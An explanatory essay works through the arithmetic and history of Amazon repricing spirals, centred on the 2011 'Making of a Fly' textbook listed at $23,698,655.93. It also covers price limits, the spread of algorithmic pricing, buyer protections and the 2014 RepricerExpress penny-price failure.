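# Why early repricing spirals did little harm and whether automated buyers change that

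## How did a textbook come to be listed at $23.7 million?

A repricing spiral happens when two or more pricing programs react to each other's changes and push prices further and further up or down. The best-known case took place on Amazon in April 2011. Two booksellers each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook on developmental biology by Peter Lawrence, and their programs raised the more expensive copy to $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping, which nobody paid. The story spread online as a joke, but it also left enough exact prices to work out how the spiral ran and roughly when it began. The mechanism matters more now that software has started to do some of the buying.

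### Listings and repricers

Amazon sells its own stock and also lists goods from independent sellers. A seller with a copy of a book adds a listing to that book's page, giving a price, a condition (new or used) and a shipping charge. The page shows competing listings together, so sellers can see each other's prices, and so can a program. A listing can stay up for weeks at an absurd price without anyone paying it.

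A repricer is software that changes a seller's prices automatically, usually in response to competitors' prices. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) surveys the companies that sell such software and distinguishes fixed-rule repricers, which apply instructions the seller chose beforehand, from self-learning ones, which try out prices and adjust to what customers and rivals do. The programs in the textbook case behaved like very simple fixed-rule repricers. Repricers are useful to used-book dealers, who may list many thousands of items. Victor Rosenman, head of the repricing company Feedvisor, told CNN that nobody can keep up by hand with the prices of more than about a hundred items (John D. Sutter, *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93*, 2011).

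Dan Gregory, of the dealer Between the Covers Rare Books, priced his own stock by hand and watched repricing programs from outside. In *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (2011), he explained that a novice who knows nothing about a book, but sees a rival copy at $50, has two shortcuts. He can ask $49 to look like the bargain, or $55 to imply that his copy is better or that he is a better class of bookseller. The programs of the time applied both shortcuts, sometimes several times a day, to thousands of books that nobody at the firm had looked at. An upward spiral needs one seller who asks more than a rival and a rival who prices just below that seller.

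### Ten days in April

The fullest account is *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, which Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, posted on his blog on 22 April 2011. According to Eisen, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of Lawrence's book, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the price of the other as $2,198,177.95.

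Eisen first suspected that a graduate student with time to spare was responsible. But the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were real businesses; one had received over 8,000 customer ratings in the past year and the other over 125,000. When he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen, and the gap between them had shrunk from more than $400,000 to less than $5,000. By the end of that day, the more expensive copy had gone up again, widening the gap. He divided the higher price by the lower and got 1.270589, the same ratio as the day before.

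From then on Eisen checked the prices constantly and found the full pattern. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. The two prices stayed close for several hours, until bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new, higher one. According to Sutter, Eisen watched from 8 to 18 April.

| When | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First look | $1,730,045.91 | $2,198,177.95 |
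| Next day, on reloading | nearly $2.8 million | nearly $2.8 million |
| End of that day | nearly $2.8 million | $3,536,675.57 |
| 18 April | about $18.65 million (calculated) | $23,698,655.93 |
| 19 April | $106.23 | $134.97 |

On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. This drop is the only sign of human intervention in the sequence. The program used by bordeebook kept applying its old rule to the new price, since its next price, $134.97, is $106.23 times 1.27059.

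Correcting one price left the pricing mechanism in place, and the spiral soon started again. Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book back at $237.19 on 23 April. Four more daily rounds at the old ratios would have produced about $275 from profnath and $349 from bordeebook, and no other number of rounds gives $237.19, so one of the sellers had probably changed something. A commenter on the blog post *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) later reported that profnath had left the page and that only bordeebook remained, asking about $1,000. If that is right, the spiral stopped because one of the two sellers left.

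### Why bordeebook asked more than its rival

The seller profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin, as a shop might charge $9.98 when its neighbour charges $10.00. Bordeebook's strategy is odder, since a seller who always charges 27% more than a competitor for the same book should expect to sell nothing.

Eisen considered whether bordeebook was relying on its reputation, since some buyers will pay a few dollars more to a seller with a long record of satisfied customers. He thought this would be risky for a seller with an unsold copy in stock. He guessed instead that bordeebook had no copy. It had seen profnath's listing, he supposed, then listed the same title and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. The markup would have had to cover the cost of getting the book and leave some profit.

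Gregory's description of the trade allows another explanation, that the high price may have been meant to make a careless buyer believe the copy was special. He added that some firms underprice everyone under one selling name and overprice everyone under another. The recorded prices fit both this explanation and Eisen's, because each would produce a fixed markup over the rival's price. Eisen's guess fits the size of the markup fairly well, since 27% is a lot to add just to suggest quality and about what a middleman might need, but it remains a guess. If he was right, an order at $23.7 million would have required bordeebook to buy the book from profnath for $18.65 million.

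### The arithmetic of the spiral

Take any price that profnath is asking and call it P. In the first half of a round, bordeebook moves to 1.270589 × P. In the second half, profnath moves to 0.9983 times that figure. One full round therefore takes profnath's price from P to

0.9983 × 1.270589 × P = 1.2684 × P.

The number 1.2684 is the multiplier, the factor by which a price changes in one full round of a spiral. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so a price that started at P reached P × 1.2684ⁿ after n rounds. At that rate, a price doubles in log 2 ÷ log 1.2684 rounds, or about 2.9. At one round a day, the book's price doubled roughly every three days.

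The formula matches the prices recorded at the time. Two rounds from bordeebook's first recorded price of $2,198,177.95 give $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the second day. Ten rounds multiply a price by 10.78, which takes profnath's starting price of $1,730,045.91 to about $18.65 million. Dividing bordeebook's peak of $23,698,655.93 by 1.270589, its markup over profnath's price, gives $18,651,709. The two results differ by less than $30, and the ten rounds match the ten days between 8 and 18 April. The two constants account for the whole climb, without any demand for the book or decision by a person.

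Neither constant looks dangerous by itself. A discount of 0.17% is a normal way to win a sale, and a 27% markup is modest for retail. But sellers who undercut usually do so by very little. To cancel bordeebook's markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21%. Against an undercut of 0.17%, any regular markup above 0.17% makes the price grow.

### How long had it been running?

Working backwards with the same formula gives an estimate of when the spiral started, but a less certain one, because nobody recorded the earlier prices. If profnath's copy began at about $106, the price it returned to on 19 April, and both rules stayed constant, it would have taken about 41 rounds to reach $1.73 million. At one round a day, the spiral would have started in late February 2011, about six weeks before anybody in Eisen's laboratory looked at the page.

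The estimate depends less on the starting price than on the assumption that the pricing rules stayed constant. Starting at $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, adds fewer than five rounds, and starting at $1,000 removes nine or ten. The odd price of $237.19 on 23 April suggests that at least one seller changed its settings from time to time, and a two-week pause in a program would shift the estimated date by two weeks. The figures support no estimate more precise than a month or two of unnoticed growth.

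This stretch of time is an example of a window for intervention, the time between a price leaving its plausible range and the first irreversible sale at that price. During the window, anyone who spots the mistake can correct it at no cost. Suppose that a new copy of an out-of-print textbook might be worth $500, which is a generous figure. By the estimate above, profnath's price passed $500 in the seventh round, in early March, and the window stayed open until the correction on 19 April, more than six weeks later. No buyer came forward in that time, and for most of it nobody was trying to correct the price.

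### When prices rise, fall or stand still

Eisen concluded that an upward price spiral requires only two sellers who each set their price as a multiple of the other's, with factors whose product is greater than 1. If that product, the multiplier, is less than 1, prices fall instead.

When the multiplier is above 1, prices grow without limit, rising by a larger amount each round. When it is exactly 1, they stop changing after the first adjustment. This happens if both sellers match each other's price, or if one charges 25% more than its rival and the other 20% less (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), though two independent sellers are unlikely to strike that balance by accident. When the multiplier is below 1, prices fall. If each seller undercuts the other by 1%, the multiplier is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the price halves about every 35 rounds and a $20 book falls to one cent in fewer than 400.

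Price spirals usually run downward, because most sellers use repricers to undercut a competitor. Gregory described used books whose prices fall to a penny, with the seller living off the shipping charge. In Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, a study of e-commerce data, sellers who started to use repricing tools cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. People rarely share screenshots of books listed at $0.01, which may be one reason the fly textbook is much better known than these cases.

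The multiplier describes rules that work in percentages, but some rules add or subtract a fixed sum instead. Calzolari and Hanspach reproduce an example from the repricer Prisync, in which a seller asks to be priced €5 above its cheapest competitor. If its only competitor undercuts it by a cent, each round adds €4.99, however high the price already is. Starting from €100, the pair would need about 200,000 rounds to reach €1 million, compared with 39 under the two booksellers' rules.

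A third seller can stop a spiral. Many repricers base their price on the cheapest rival's, so a seller who never changes his price limits how high the others go. If a third new copy had been listed at a fixed $90, the undercutting program would have gone to $89.85 and stayed there, and the program with the 27% markup would have settled at about $114. The fifteen used copies of the fly textbook, priced from $35.54, should have held prices down in the same way. They didn't, so the two programs must have been comparing their prices only with those of new copies, and there were only two. With the right mixture of rules, though, more sellers could produce even more bizarre results, as Eisen expected.

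A seller can also stop the process by giving the repricer a maximum and a minimum price. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, its price would have stopped there and bordeebook's would have stopped at about $254, which is 1.270589 times $200, so a limit in one program would have capped both prices. Rosenman told Sutter that price ceilings and floors would easily have prevented the episode, and he called leaving them out "a very basic mistake". A minimum price stops a downward spiral in the same way, and the seller can set it high enough to cover the cost of the goods.

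Sellers who set price limits can also choose what happens when the rule yields a price outside them. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people design repricing rules on a dashboard closely modelled on commercial ones. If a rule yielded a price outside the limits, the program could go to the maximum, go to the minimum or stay at the current price. These responses affect a spiral very differently. With the textbook ratios, a maximum of $200 and a minimum of $80, going to the minimum would make profnath's price climb from $80 to about $163 and fall back to $80 every four rounds, for as long as both programs ran.

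Repricing companies also sell strategies designed to raise prices. Sellers using what Musolff calls "resetting" strategies regularly raise their price after a run of undercutting, hoping that rivals will follow. Where fewer than six serious competitors sold the product, market prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted one of these strategies. The resulting price cycles were still relatively rare in his data, and unlike the fly textbook's price, they move within limits.

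### Automated pricing since 2011

In 2011, most of CNN's readers did not know that programs set prices on Amazon, and neither did Eisen. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on the site. By 2018, the average product price there reportedly changed every ten minutes.

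Calzolari and Hanspach counted 185 repricing tools from 130 firms, some costing a few dozen euros a month. Amazon also gives sellers a simple one for free, which lets them set price limits. More than half of the sellers on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, may be using such software. Just over half of the 185 tools advertise some form of AI, but advertisements are a poor guide to what sellers use. In September 2026, Hillenbrand and colleagues still described rule-based tools as vastly more common in e-commerce than complex AI ones. Programs like the one that priced the fly textbook are therefore still common, although they now usually let sellers set a maximum price.

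The practice has also spread well beyond online marketplaces. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) reports a Bank of England survey in which 21% of firms in consumer-facing industries said they use algorithms to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors' prices. The firms expected that share to reach 31% within a year. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that digital price tags are rapidly replacing paper ones in American supermarkets, and legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills this year. Most of this software is unrelated to spirals. Electronic tags let a supermarket change prices quickly, but a spiral requires rivals whose pricing rules react to each other.

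Repricing has become faster as well as more common. Vendors of the tools that Calzolari and Hanspach examined typically promise to reprice hundreds or thousands of products within a few minutes. Amazon restricts how often outside software may query its systems, however, and Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, point out that such restrictions encourage repricers to work in periodic batches instead of continuously. The speed of a spiral also depends on how often the slower seller reprices, which in 2011 was once a day. But at ten minutes a round, the 41 rounds that raised the fly textbook's price from about $106 to $1.73 million would take less than seven hours.

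## Why did nobody lose money on the textbook?

The usual explanation, which was circulating within days, is mostly right. The Dish's *A $23,698,655.93 Book* (2011) quotes M. A. Orthofer of the book blog The Literary Saloon, who found the story amusing, "especially since no one was obligated to buy at these prices". The argument is that an offer costs nobody anything until somebody accepts it, that people saw the price was ridiculous and didn't buy, and that someone noticed the mistake and corrected it before a careless buyer came along. But there is very little evidence that someone noticed the mistake, and the buyers' refusal explains less than it seems to.

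### What an unaccepted offer costs

An absurdly high price can still lose sales. If profnath had a copy, it went about six weeks with almost no chance of selling it. Other sellers can lose sales too. In *Bookjacking* (Langer, 2021), an edited discussion among online booksellers, Jeremy Moberg-Sarver of 86 Books described a CD that his shop offered for $19.98. Amazon's search results gave more prominence to a duplicate page where another seller asked $898.87. Moberg-Sarver thought a shopper would assume the $898.87 copy was the only one and give up.

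These losses are small. Large losses occur when a buyer accepts the price, and by then it is too late to correct it. In *URGENT*, a post on Amazon's forum for European sellers, Seller_m5CFZOyYOWL8C described cutting the price of a £599 product to £10 for one minute to see how the fees changed. In that minute, buyers the seller thought were probably bots bought 30 units. The seller corrected the price immediately, but 18 of the orders shipped anyway.

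The textbook's price rose, which was the safer direction because a price that is far too high usually repels buyers. Prices that are far too low attract them. Smith (2014) reported in *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* that a software fault let British sellers' stock go for as little as a penny.

### What protected buyers in 2011

At least six conditions helped keep anyone from losing money on the textbook, but only two of them affected the spiral itself.

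| Condition | How it prevented a loss | Effect on the spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers knew roughly what a textbook costs | They refused | None |
| Used copies on the same page, from $35.54 | Readers had a cheap alternative | None, since the repricers ignored used copies |
| One round a day | Sellers had weeks to correct the price | Slowed it |
| Prices too large for an ordinary card | A payment would have failed | None |
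| A single title with few readers | Few people saw the listing | None |
| Sellers could change a price at will | A correction before any sale cost nothing | Interrupted it on 19 April |

Cases where one of these conditions was missing give some idea of how much each mattered. A commenter on MetaFilter's *Your price is lifting mine higher* (2011) had twice bought the same book through Amazon as a gift, for $11 and then for $9. The next time, the only copy left cost $1,700. The commenter refused to buy it, even with no cheaper copy on the page for comparison, and watched the price fall to $416 over several months. A reference price, which a buyer uses to judge whether an offer is normal, can come from memory as well as from the page.

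A buyer with neither source is easier to overcharge. A commenter on Samizdata's *Sunday night strangeness* (2013) had heard of sellers who exploit wish lists. Somebody puts a $5 item on a list, the item goes out of production, and a seller offers it at $3,000. An aunt then assumes from the price that her relative wants a rare collectible. The story is second-hand, but it shows how someone buying for another person can mistake a wrong price for evidence of value.

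Buyers who know what a thing is worth can still overpay if they don't look at the price. The Samizdata blogger, who had hoped to pay under £10 for a sewing manual, nearly pressed the one-click button before noticing that it cost more than £200. In March 2018 Barbara Carroll, who manages office buildings in Georgia, ordered three cartons of toilet paper for $88.17, and the seller charged her $7,455 for delivery. According to Good Morning America, she discovered the charge days later on her bank statement. *Woman Charged Over $7,000 for Toilet Paper Ordered on Amazon* (Gray, 2018) reports that her refund took more than two months. CBS News described a similar case in which a Tennessee shopper paid $1,080 to have $24 worth of paper plates shipped, and learned of it when her husband saw the bill.

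In both cases the excess was in the shipping charge, which people probably check less carefully than the price, and neither case was a spiral. But they do show that people sometimes pay absurd sums. The local television station KIII partly blamed Carroll for not checking the final delivery bill. Final approval, when a person is shown the total price and agrees to it before payment, protects only buyers who read the total.

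Card limits protected buyers only late in the spiral. If an ordinary card declined charges above $10,000, a careless buyer could still have bought the book at any point during the roughly 13 days in March when its price rose from $500 to $10,000.

People probably escaped harm on those days because so few were looking. Peter Andrews, a former Amazon brand specialist, explained the economics of overpricing in The New Daily's *Amazon’s curious case of the $2600 used paperback* (2018), a reprint from the New York Times. With a $10 book at $610, he said, "all I need to do is get one person to buy it". Suppose that one listing in 100,000 finds such a person in a year. A single biology textbook would almost never find one, but a seller with two million listings would make 20 such sales a year.

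Because prices changed once a day, the sellers had weeks to correct the mistake, but each believable price also stayed on the page for a whole day. Buyers were safer because the price rose in such large steps that it soon became absurdly high. With a multiplier of 1.02, the price would take 35 rounds to double instead of three, and during that time the book would look merely expensive to shoppers.

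viaLibri's *Algorithmic book pricing and its implications* recounts an early worry about buying books without a person checking the price. A member of the Antiquarian Booksellers Association noticed out-of-print textbooks at prices of up to six figures. He wondered whether this was a scam aimed at careless librarians who used automated ordering systems and might not notice what they paid. The post suggests that badly designed pricing software was a likelier cause and calls such prices "probably harmless". It is probably right about the cause, but the prices are harmless only if a person looks at them before paying, and the bookseller doubted that this would always happen.

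### Refusal did not slow the spiral

Buyers lost no money because they refused to buy the textbook. Their refusal did not affect the price, even after a month without an order, because neither repricer's rule took sales into account.

Some pricing rules lower the price when nobody buys. The copy that fell from $1,700 to $416 may have been priced by one. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Some restrictions apply* (2011) pointed out that a seller who believes he has the only copy can sensibly start very high and lower the price until somebody buys, as in a descending auction. But to stop the textbook's price from rising, such a rule would have had to make cuts large enough to outweigh bordeebook's markup every day. An ordinary markdown of a few percent a week would have made little noticeable difference.

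Buyers lost no money because they refused to buy, but their refusal also let the spiral continue. A purchase could have ended it immediately. If profnath had only one copy, selling it would have removed the listing, and bordeebook's program would have had no new price to multiply.

Profnath's listing disappeared a few days after the correction. On 23 April, when Anderson found the book at $237.19, Braverman (2011), in *Amazon's $24m book*, saw bordeebook asking $977 and no copy from profnath. The second price is more than four times the first, far too big a jump for one round at the old ratios. Two days later, the price was $976.98, according to CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011). It had barely moved, if at all, since Braverman saw it, though Eisen thought it was climbing again. A MetaFilter commenter found an unrelated book in bordeebook's shop at $956.98, so these may be default prices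 for titles on which the program finds no competitor.

Nobody knows whether profnath withdrew its copy or sold it. If a customer bought it after the correction, the price was probably between $100 and a few hundred dollars, which may have been reasonable for a new copy of an out-of-print textbook.

### Who noticed?

Eisen published his post three days after the prices fell, and press coverage followed. His brother's *Compilation of links about my brother Michael's story* (phylogenomics.me, 2011) lists 15 articles and posts in several languages. This coverage was a reaction to Eisen's post, so it can't have caused the correction.

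Until then, the people known to have been following the price were Eisen and those he had told, including Peter Lawrence, to whom he sent a screenshot. Any of them could have written to profnath, but there is no report that anyone did, and people who find a mistake entertaining have little reason to point it out. Eisen watched with amusement, and he and his friends discussed how they might exploit such predictable pricing. *How the robots bid a book up to $23,000,000 at Amazon*, a post on Joho the Blog, expresses regret that a human stepped in before the price could reach the trillions.

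The remaining possibilities are that somebody at profnath intervened or that its software changed. Anderson wrote that profnath noticed, but gave no source, and neither Amazon nor the two booksellers answered CNN's questions. Gregory doubted that anybody deliberately sets a book price ending in 93 cents, and $106.23 doesn't look like a price a person would choose either. Perhaps someone changed a setting and let the program calculate the new price, or perhaps the program reset itself.

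Outsiders who notice a strange price can sometimes get it corrected by telling someone who can change it. One Crooked Timber commenter had emailed several sellers about strange prices, and usually got an apology and a new price within a couple of days. When the New York Times showed Amazon some extreme examples in 2018, the company said that they were errors and that it had removed them.

But mistakes can also last for years. Language Log's *Book price puzzle* (2022) describes a book that Amazon listed at $33,634.25 while another site had it for $17.76. A commenter who looked up its price history found that it had cost about $11 until November 2020, when it jumped to $850, and that it reached $38,000 in July 2021. People can also react to high prices that aren't mistakes. In 2020, expensive cabinets on the furniture site Wayfair set off a conspiracy theory. Fortune (2020) quotes Wayfair as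 saying that the cabinets were industrial-grade and accurately priced, and that the company had taken them down temporarily to improve the descriptions.

### Prices that are only slightly silly

The fly textbook offers limited reassurance about other pricing spirals, because people remember it for its absurdity. A Crooked Timber commenter suspected that the algorithms behind the occasional silly price also produce "slightly silly prices that people pay". Bueno, in *How Bots Seized Control of My Pricing Strategy*, described bots on Amazon in "epic price wars no one ever sees". People are more likely to share a screenshot of a ridiculous price than of one that is twice a book's value, but they are less likely to pay the ridiculous price. Famous pricing spirals will therefore be mostly harmless, even if harmful ones are common.

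Booksellers report that moderately overpriced books do sell. Gregory wrote that overpricing "can work" and that some sellers rely on it. Langer's discussion is about "bookjackers", who list books they don't own and order them from a real owner once a customer has paid. Eisen suspected bordeebook of doing this. Chris Volk of Bookfever.com explained why customers buy from bookjackers when the owner's copy is cheaper. An honest listing mentions a previous owner's name on the endpaper, so the customer chooses a more expensive copy described only as "very good" and receives the same book. Volk thought she had received four orders from bookjackers for one worn former library book.

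Nialle Sylvan of The Haunted Bookshop said she lets a ten-dollar markup pass but refuses to ship when "a naive customer pays double the reasonable price". These are complaints from competitors, and nobody in the discussion had sales figures. Still, Sylvan would have little need for this policy if she never received such orders. William Chrisant of the Old Florida Book Shop objected that if a willing buyer pays a willing seller, the first bookseller may have asked too little. Volk replied that the buyer doesn't know the seller has no copy, and so isn't agreeing to the deal actually on offer.

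Some of this overpricing involves repricers that raise their prices to follow each other or a human seller. Amy Ione of Diatrope Books said that when she lists a book at a fair price, the automated sellers drop their prices to just below hers, and if she then raises her price, they raise theirs. She doesn't take part, but said the increases could go on indefinitely.

Better records exist for public purchasing. In *Turning Public Money into Amazon's Profits*, Mitchell, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined the spending of 128 American cities, counties and school districts for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that campaigns against monopolies. One city paid $8.99 for a pack of markers on the same day that a nearby school district paid $28.63. In another of their examples, reported in Engadget's *Study links Amazon's algorithmic pricing with erratic, inflated costs for school districts*,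 Denver's schools bought a stapler for $15.39 and, a few days later, the same model from another seller for $61.87. Amazon disputes the study, saying that pricing research often relies on cherry-picked products and mismatched comparisons. That is a fair objection to the study's estimates of total overspending, but it does less to explain why Denver's schools paid four times as much for the same stapler within days.

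These purchases show that staff with a budget and a "buy" button will accept three or four times the normal price of a small item, but not that a spiral had raised the prices. Even absurd prices often have other causes. One seller on the Crooked Timber thread asked $999.99 for all sorts of things, which looks like a default or a maximum. Language Log's readers suggested that a seller might have pasted a stock number into the price column, or that a program had added an arbitrary sum for overseas shipping, which can raise the price of a $3 packet of hot chocolate to $300.

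Sometimes the buyer wants the price to be high. Krebs on Security's *Money Laundering Via Author Impersonation on Amazon* (2018) describes a $555 book that somebody had published under the name of the author Reames. It had sold about 70 copies in three months, judging by the earnings Amazon attributed to him. Reames suspected that the publisher was buying the copies with stolen cards and collecting the royalties.

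There seems to be no public record of a sale at a price that a spiral demonstrably produced. viaLibri's *Thoughts on Amazon’s $2630.52 Bodice Ripper* says its writer would be "astonished" to see evidence that books at such prices ever sell. That doubt is probably justified for prices in the thousands and millions. For a book priced at double its value, the lack of evidence means little, because proving such a sale would take both the book's price history and a record of the order. The customer sees only an expensive book and has no reason to suspect that two programs pushed up its price.

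## When have people bought at prices set by mistake?

Recorded losses have been much larger when prices were far too low than when they were far too high. The British penny sales mentioned earlier came from a failure of RepricerExpress, a repricer made by a small company in Derry, Northern Ireland. Between about 7 and 8 pm on Friday 12 December 2014, the software sent wrong prices to Amazon's UK site, and independent sellers' goods went on sale for 1p.

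### The penny sale

The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas* reports that mattresses, headphones, batteries, clothing and games cost a penny. The Irish Times' *Derry firm apologises for role in accidental Amazon price cut* reports that American sellers had goods priced at $0.01. One seller, commenting on the trade news site ChannelX (2014), said the fault had affected only part of the firm's stock, mainly on Amazon's German site.

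Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the items affected. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* took its figures, up to 75 million items and around 2,000 sellers, from Feedvisor, which sold a competing repricer. Seventy-five million items would average 37,500 per seller, a lot for the small family firms that spoke to the press. RepricerExpress advertised a speed of 60,000 listings an hour. Unless that was the speed for each customer, the software could not have repriced 75 million items in the time available.

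The low prices also lasted longer than an hour. RepricerExpress stopped sending wrong prices at about 8 pm, but those it had already sent stayed on Amazon until it replaced them. According to emails quoted in Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), the company was still looking for the cause at 9:33 pm and restoring the original prices at 11:08 pm. Mehboob Rasool, a mattress seller quoted in London Loves Business' *Nightmare before Christmas for Amazon sellers*, received more than 3,500 penny orders in under three hours.

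The figures below are the sellers' own. Most come from The Guardian and Channel 4 News, but those for Baby Best Buy come from Derry Daily's *DERRY COMPANY IN MORE TROUBLE OVER 1P AMAZON PRICING ERROR* (2014).

| Seller | What customers ordered | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| MB Housewares, toys and games | 1,600 orders by the end of the hour | Over £30,000 of orders already marked as dispatched |
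| Baby Best Buy, baby clothing | 30 to 40 orders a minute | £25,000 to £30,000 |
| Kiddymania, fancy dress | 675 items at 1p each | £15,000 to £20,000 |
| Go2Games, video games | 220 orders that shipped | £10,990.78 of goods sold for £146.59 |
| TV Village, televisions and phones | 59 phones, to one customer | £1,500 of stock in that order |

Several of these figures are guesses that worried people made over a weekend. Martin Le Corre of MB Housewares estimated that he had sold between £50,000 and £100,000 of stock, but said he couldn't work it out. Go2Games kept the best figures because it separated orders placed from orders shipped. According to Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company*, it would have lost well over £350,000 if every order had gone through, but it lost about £11,000, or roughly 3% of that.

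### What the buyers did

Many buyers knew the prices were wrong. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* quotes one who wrote, "I just bought an incense holder, don't even need it." Another said on Twitter that he had ordered about 500 things and would laugh if any arrived. He probably didn't expect the sellers to honour the price, but at a penny an item it cost almost nothing to try. Daniel Pizzey of Baby Best Buy saw customers order 40 or 50 of the same item for about 50p in total.

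The Conversation's *Amazon price glitch* suggests that people may have boasted about this because they saw Amazon as the only loser. Jess Wright of Go2Games also had the impression that most of her customers thought they were buying from Amazon and that nobody would get hurt. Some of them sent their goods back after her company published an appeal explaining what had happened, so a few buyers did behave differently once they knew who bore the loss.

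Publicity also had a different effect in 2014 than in 2011. People who noticed the fly textbook in 2011 shared a screenshot, which did no harm. In 2014 people posted links, and Go2Games thought that some buyers had targeted it directly as a result. The most helpful onlooker, a competitor of Le Corre's, rang to ask whether he realised that all his listings were at a penny. Le Corre immediately took his shop offline.

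### Which orders Amazon could stop

Whether a seller lost money depended mainly on where the stock was. Sellers who packed their own orders could see that something was wrong and keep the goods. Others used Fulfilment by Amazon, a service that stores sellers' stock and ships their orders. Amazon sent out goods from its warehouses overnight without checking whether the prices made sense. Craig Constantinides of Go2Games said he could have lost more than £300,000 if he had kept more stock there, according to a Guardian report reprinted in Manchester Digital's *Amazon sellers face financial uncertainty after 1p automated pricing glitch*.

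Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders. The Go2Games figures support this, but at MB Housewares the dispatched orders came to at least 30% of the stock Le Corre thought he had sold. Orders with faster delivery seem to have been more likely to ship. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* repeats reports that priority and two-day orders shipped while Amazon cancelled many others.

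A seller using Amazon's warehouses therefore had to intervene before the first parcel left, which may have been within hours. Go2Games' staff were at their Christmas party that evening, and when Judith Blackford of Kiddymania rang Amazon, the support line had closed until morning. Stephen Palmer of TV Village did reach Amazon, but 24 hours after his call its distribution centre marked the order for 59 phones as dispatched. He said it was "very hard to put a human being into the process". Sellers reported that penny orders were still going out on Monday afternoon, almost three days after the failure.

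Cancelling orders could also harm sellers. Rasool feared that Amazon would suspend his account if he cancelled his 3,500 orders, and that he would go bankrupt if he sent them. Amazon promised not to penalise anyone, but it could not stop customers from complaining. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* describes a shop that received three one-star reviews on the Friday, one of them from a customer who thought the cancellation was a trick to make him pay more. Regulators sometimes side with customers whose orders are cancelled. DHA's *‘Fiyat hatası’ gerekçesiyle iptal edilen siparişe 1 milyon TL ceza* reports that Turkey's Advertising Board fined one company about 1.08 million lira for cancelling orders because of a "price error".

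Amazon refused to compensate the sellers and referred them to RepricerExpress, which apologised but had not offered compensation by the following Wednesday. Some sellers had hired lawyers by then, but worried that a company with offices above a pub would collapse before it could pay them.

### A spiral or a software fault?

Fortune wrote that the RepricerExpress software had generated "a self-reinforcing loop" in which it repriced goods down to a penny, but gave no source for this. RepricerExpress said only that a problem had caused it to send incorrect prices to Amazon, and it doesn't seem to have published a cause since. If there was such a loop, this would be by far the best-documented case of a repricing spiral costing sellers a great deal of money.

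An ordinary spiral would have been too slow to bring Kiddymania's prices down to a penny in an hour. Some of its penny items should have cost £100. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, a price takes about 460 rounds to fall from £100 to 1p, so doing it in an hour would take a round every eight seconds. At one round a minute, which is still faster than most vendors promise, each round would have had to cut the price by 14%.

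A spiral should also have stopped at the sellers' minimum prices. RepricerExpress let its customers set a minimum, but Practical Ecommerce points out that the software somehow ignored it. Minimums did work during a fault at another company. In April 2018, users of Informed Repricer (2018) noticed that their prices kept dropping even when they had already won the Buy Box, the main purchase button on an Amazon page. The program had failed to recognise that they had won it, so it kept cutting prices until it reached each seller's minimum.

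A loop may still have spread the damage. Once the fault had priced one shop's board game at 1p, RepricerExpress could have matched that price for other customers selling the same game, if their minimum prices had failed too. Fortune may have meant this. Feedvisor said that none of its own customers suffered, which suggests that competition alone was not enough to push a price down to a penny. The most likely explanation is a software fault that bypassed the minimum prices, perhaps followed by some copying.

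The cause of a pricing mistake affects how much warning a seller gets and what can prevent it. A spiral passes through many intermediate prices, and somebody may notice one of them, while a software fault can take a price from £100 to 1p in a single update. A minimum price stops a downward spiral, but in 2014 sellers who had set one still lost their stock because the limit was part of the program that failed. A second limit, held by Amazon, might have caught the error. The week before the failure, Amazon had told its UK sellers that from 14 January 2015 they would have to give it a minimum and maximum price for each product or accept its default rules for detecting errors. An earlier repricing failure in 2012 had reportedly affected about 100 merchants.

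The customers saw only a low price, whatever its cause, so the episode is weak evidence about spirals but much better evidence about how people respond to a mistakenly low price.

### Why low prices are harder to survive

The buyer decides whether a sale goes ahead. Nobody bought the textbook at $23.7 million, because buyers knew what books normally cost and would have borne the loss themselves. When Palmer's phones were listed at 1p, knowing the normal price gave customers a reason to buy quickly. Palmer lost money on these sales but had no chance to refuse them, because the site took the orders automatically.

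Items priced too low also sell in larger quantities than items priced too high. A buyer who carelessly pays ten times the value of a board game will probably do it only once, while one of Le Corre's customers bought 95 underpriced board games. The seller's loss on each item can't exceed its value plus fees and postage, but the number sold is limited only by the stock, and three sellers reported losing most or all of their stock within two hours.

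This leaves less time to catch a downward spiral than an upward one with the same size of step. In the earlier example, where two sellers undercut each other by 1%, the $20 book falls to $10 long before it nears a cent. A dealer who can resell it for $15 will buy it then, while the price still looks like an ordinary discount, and the seller will have lost the book.

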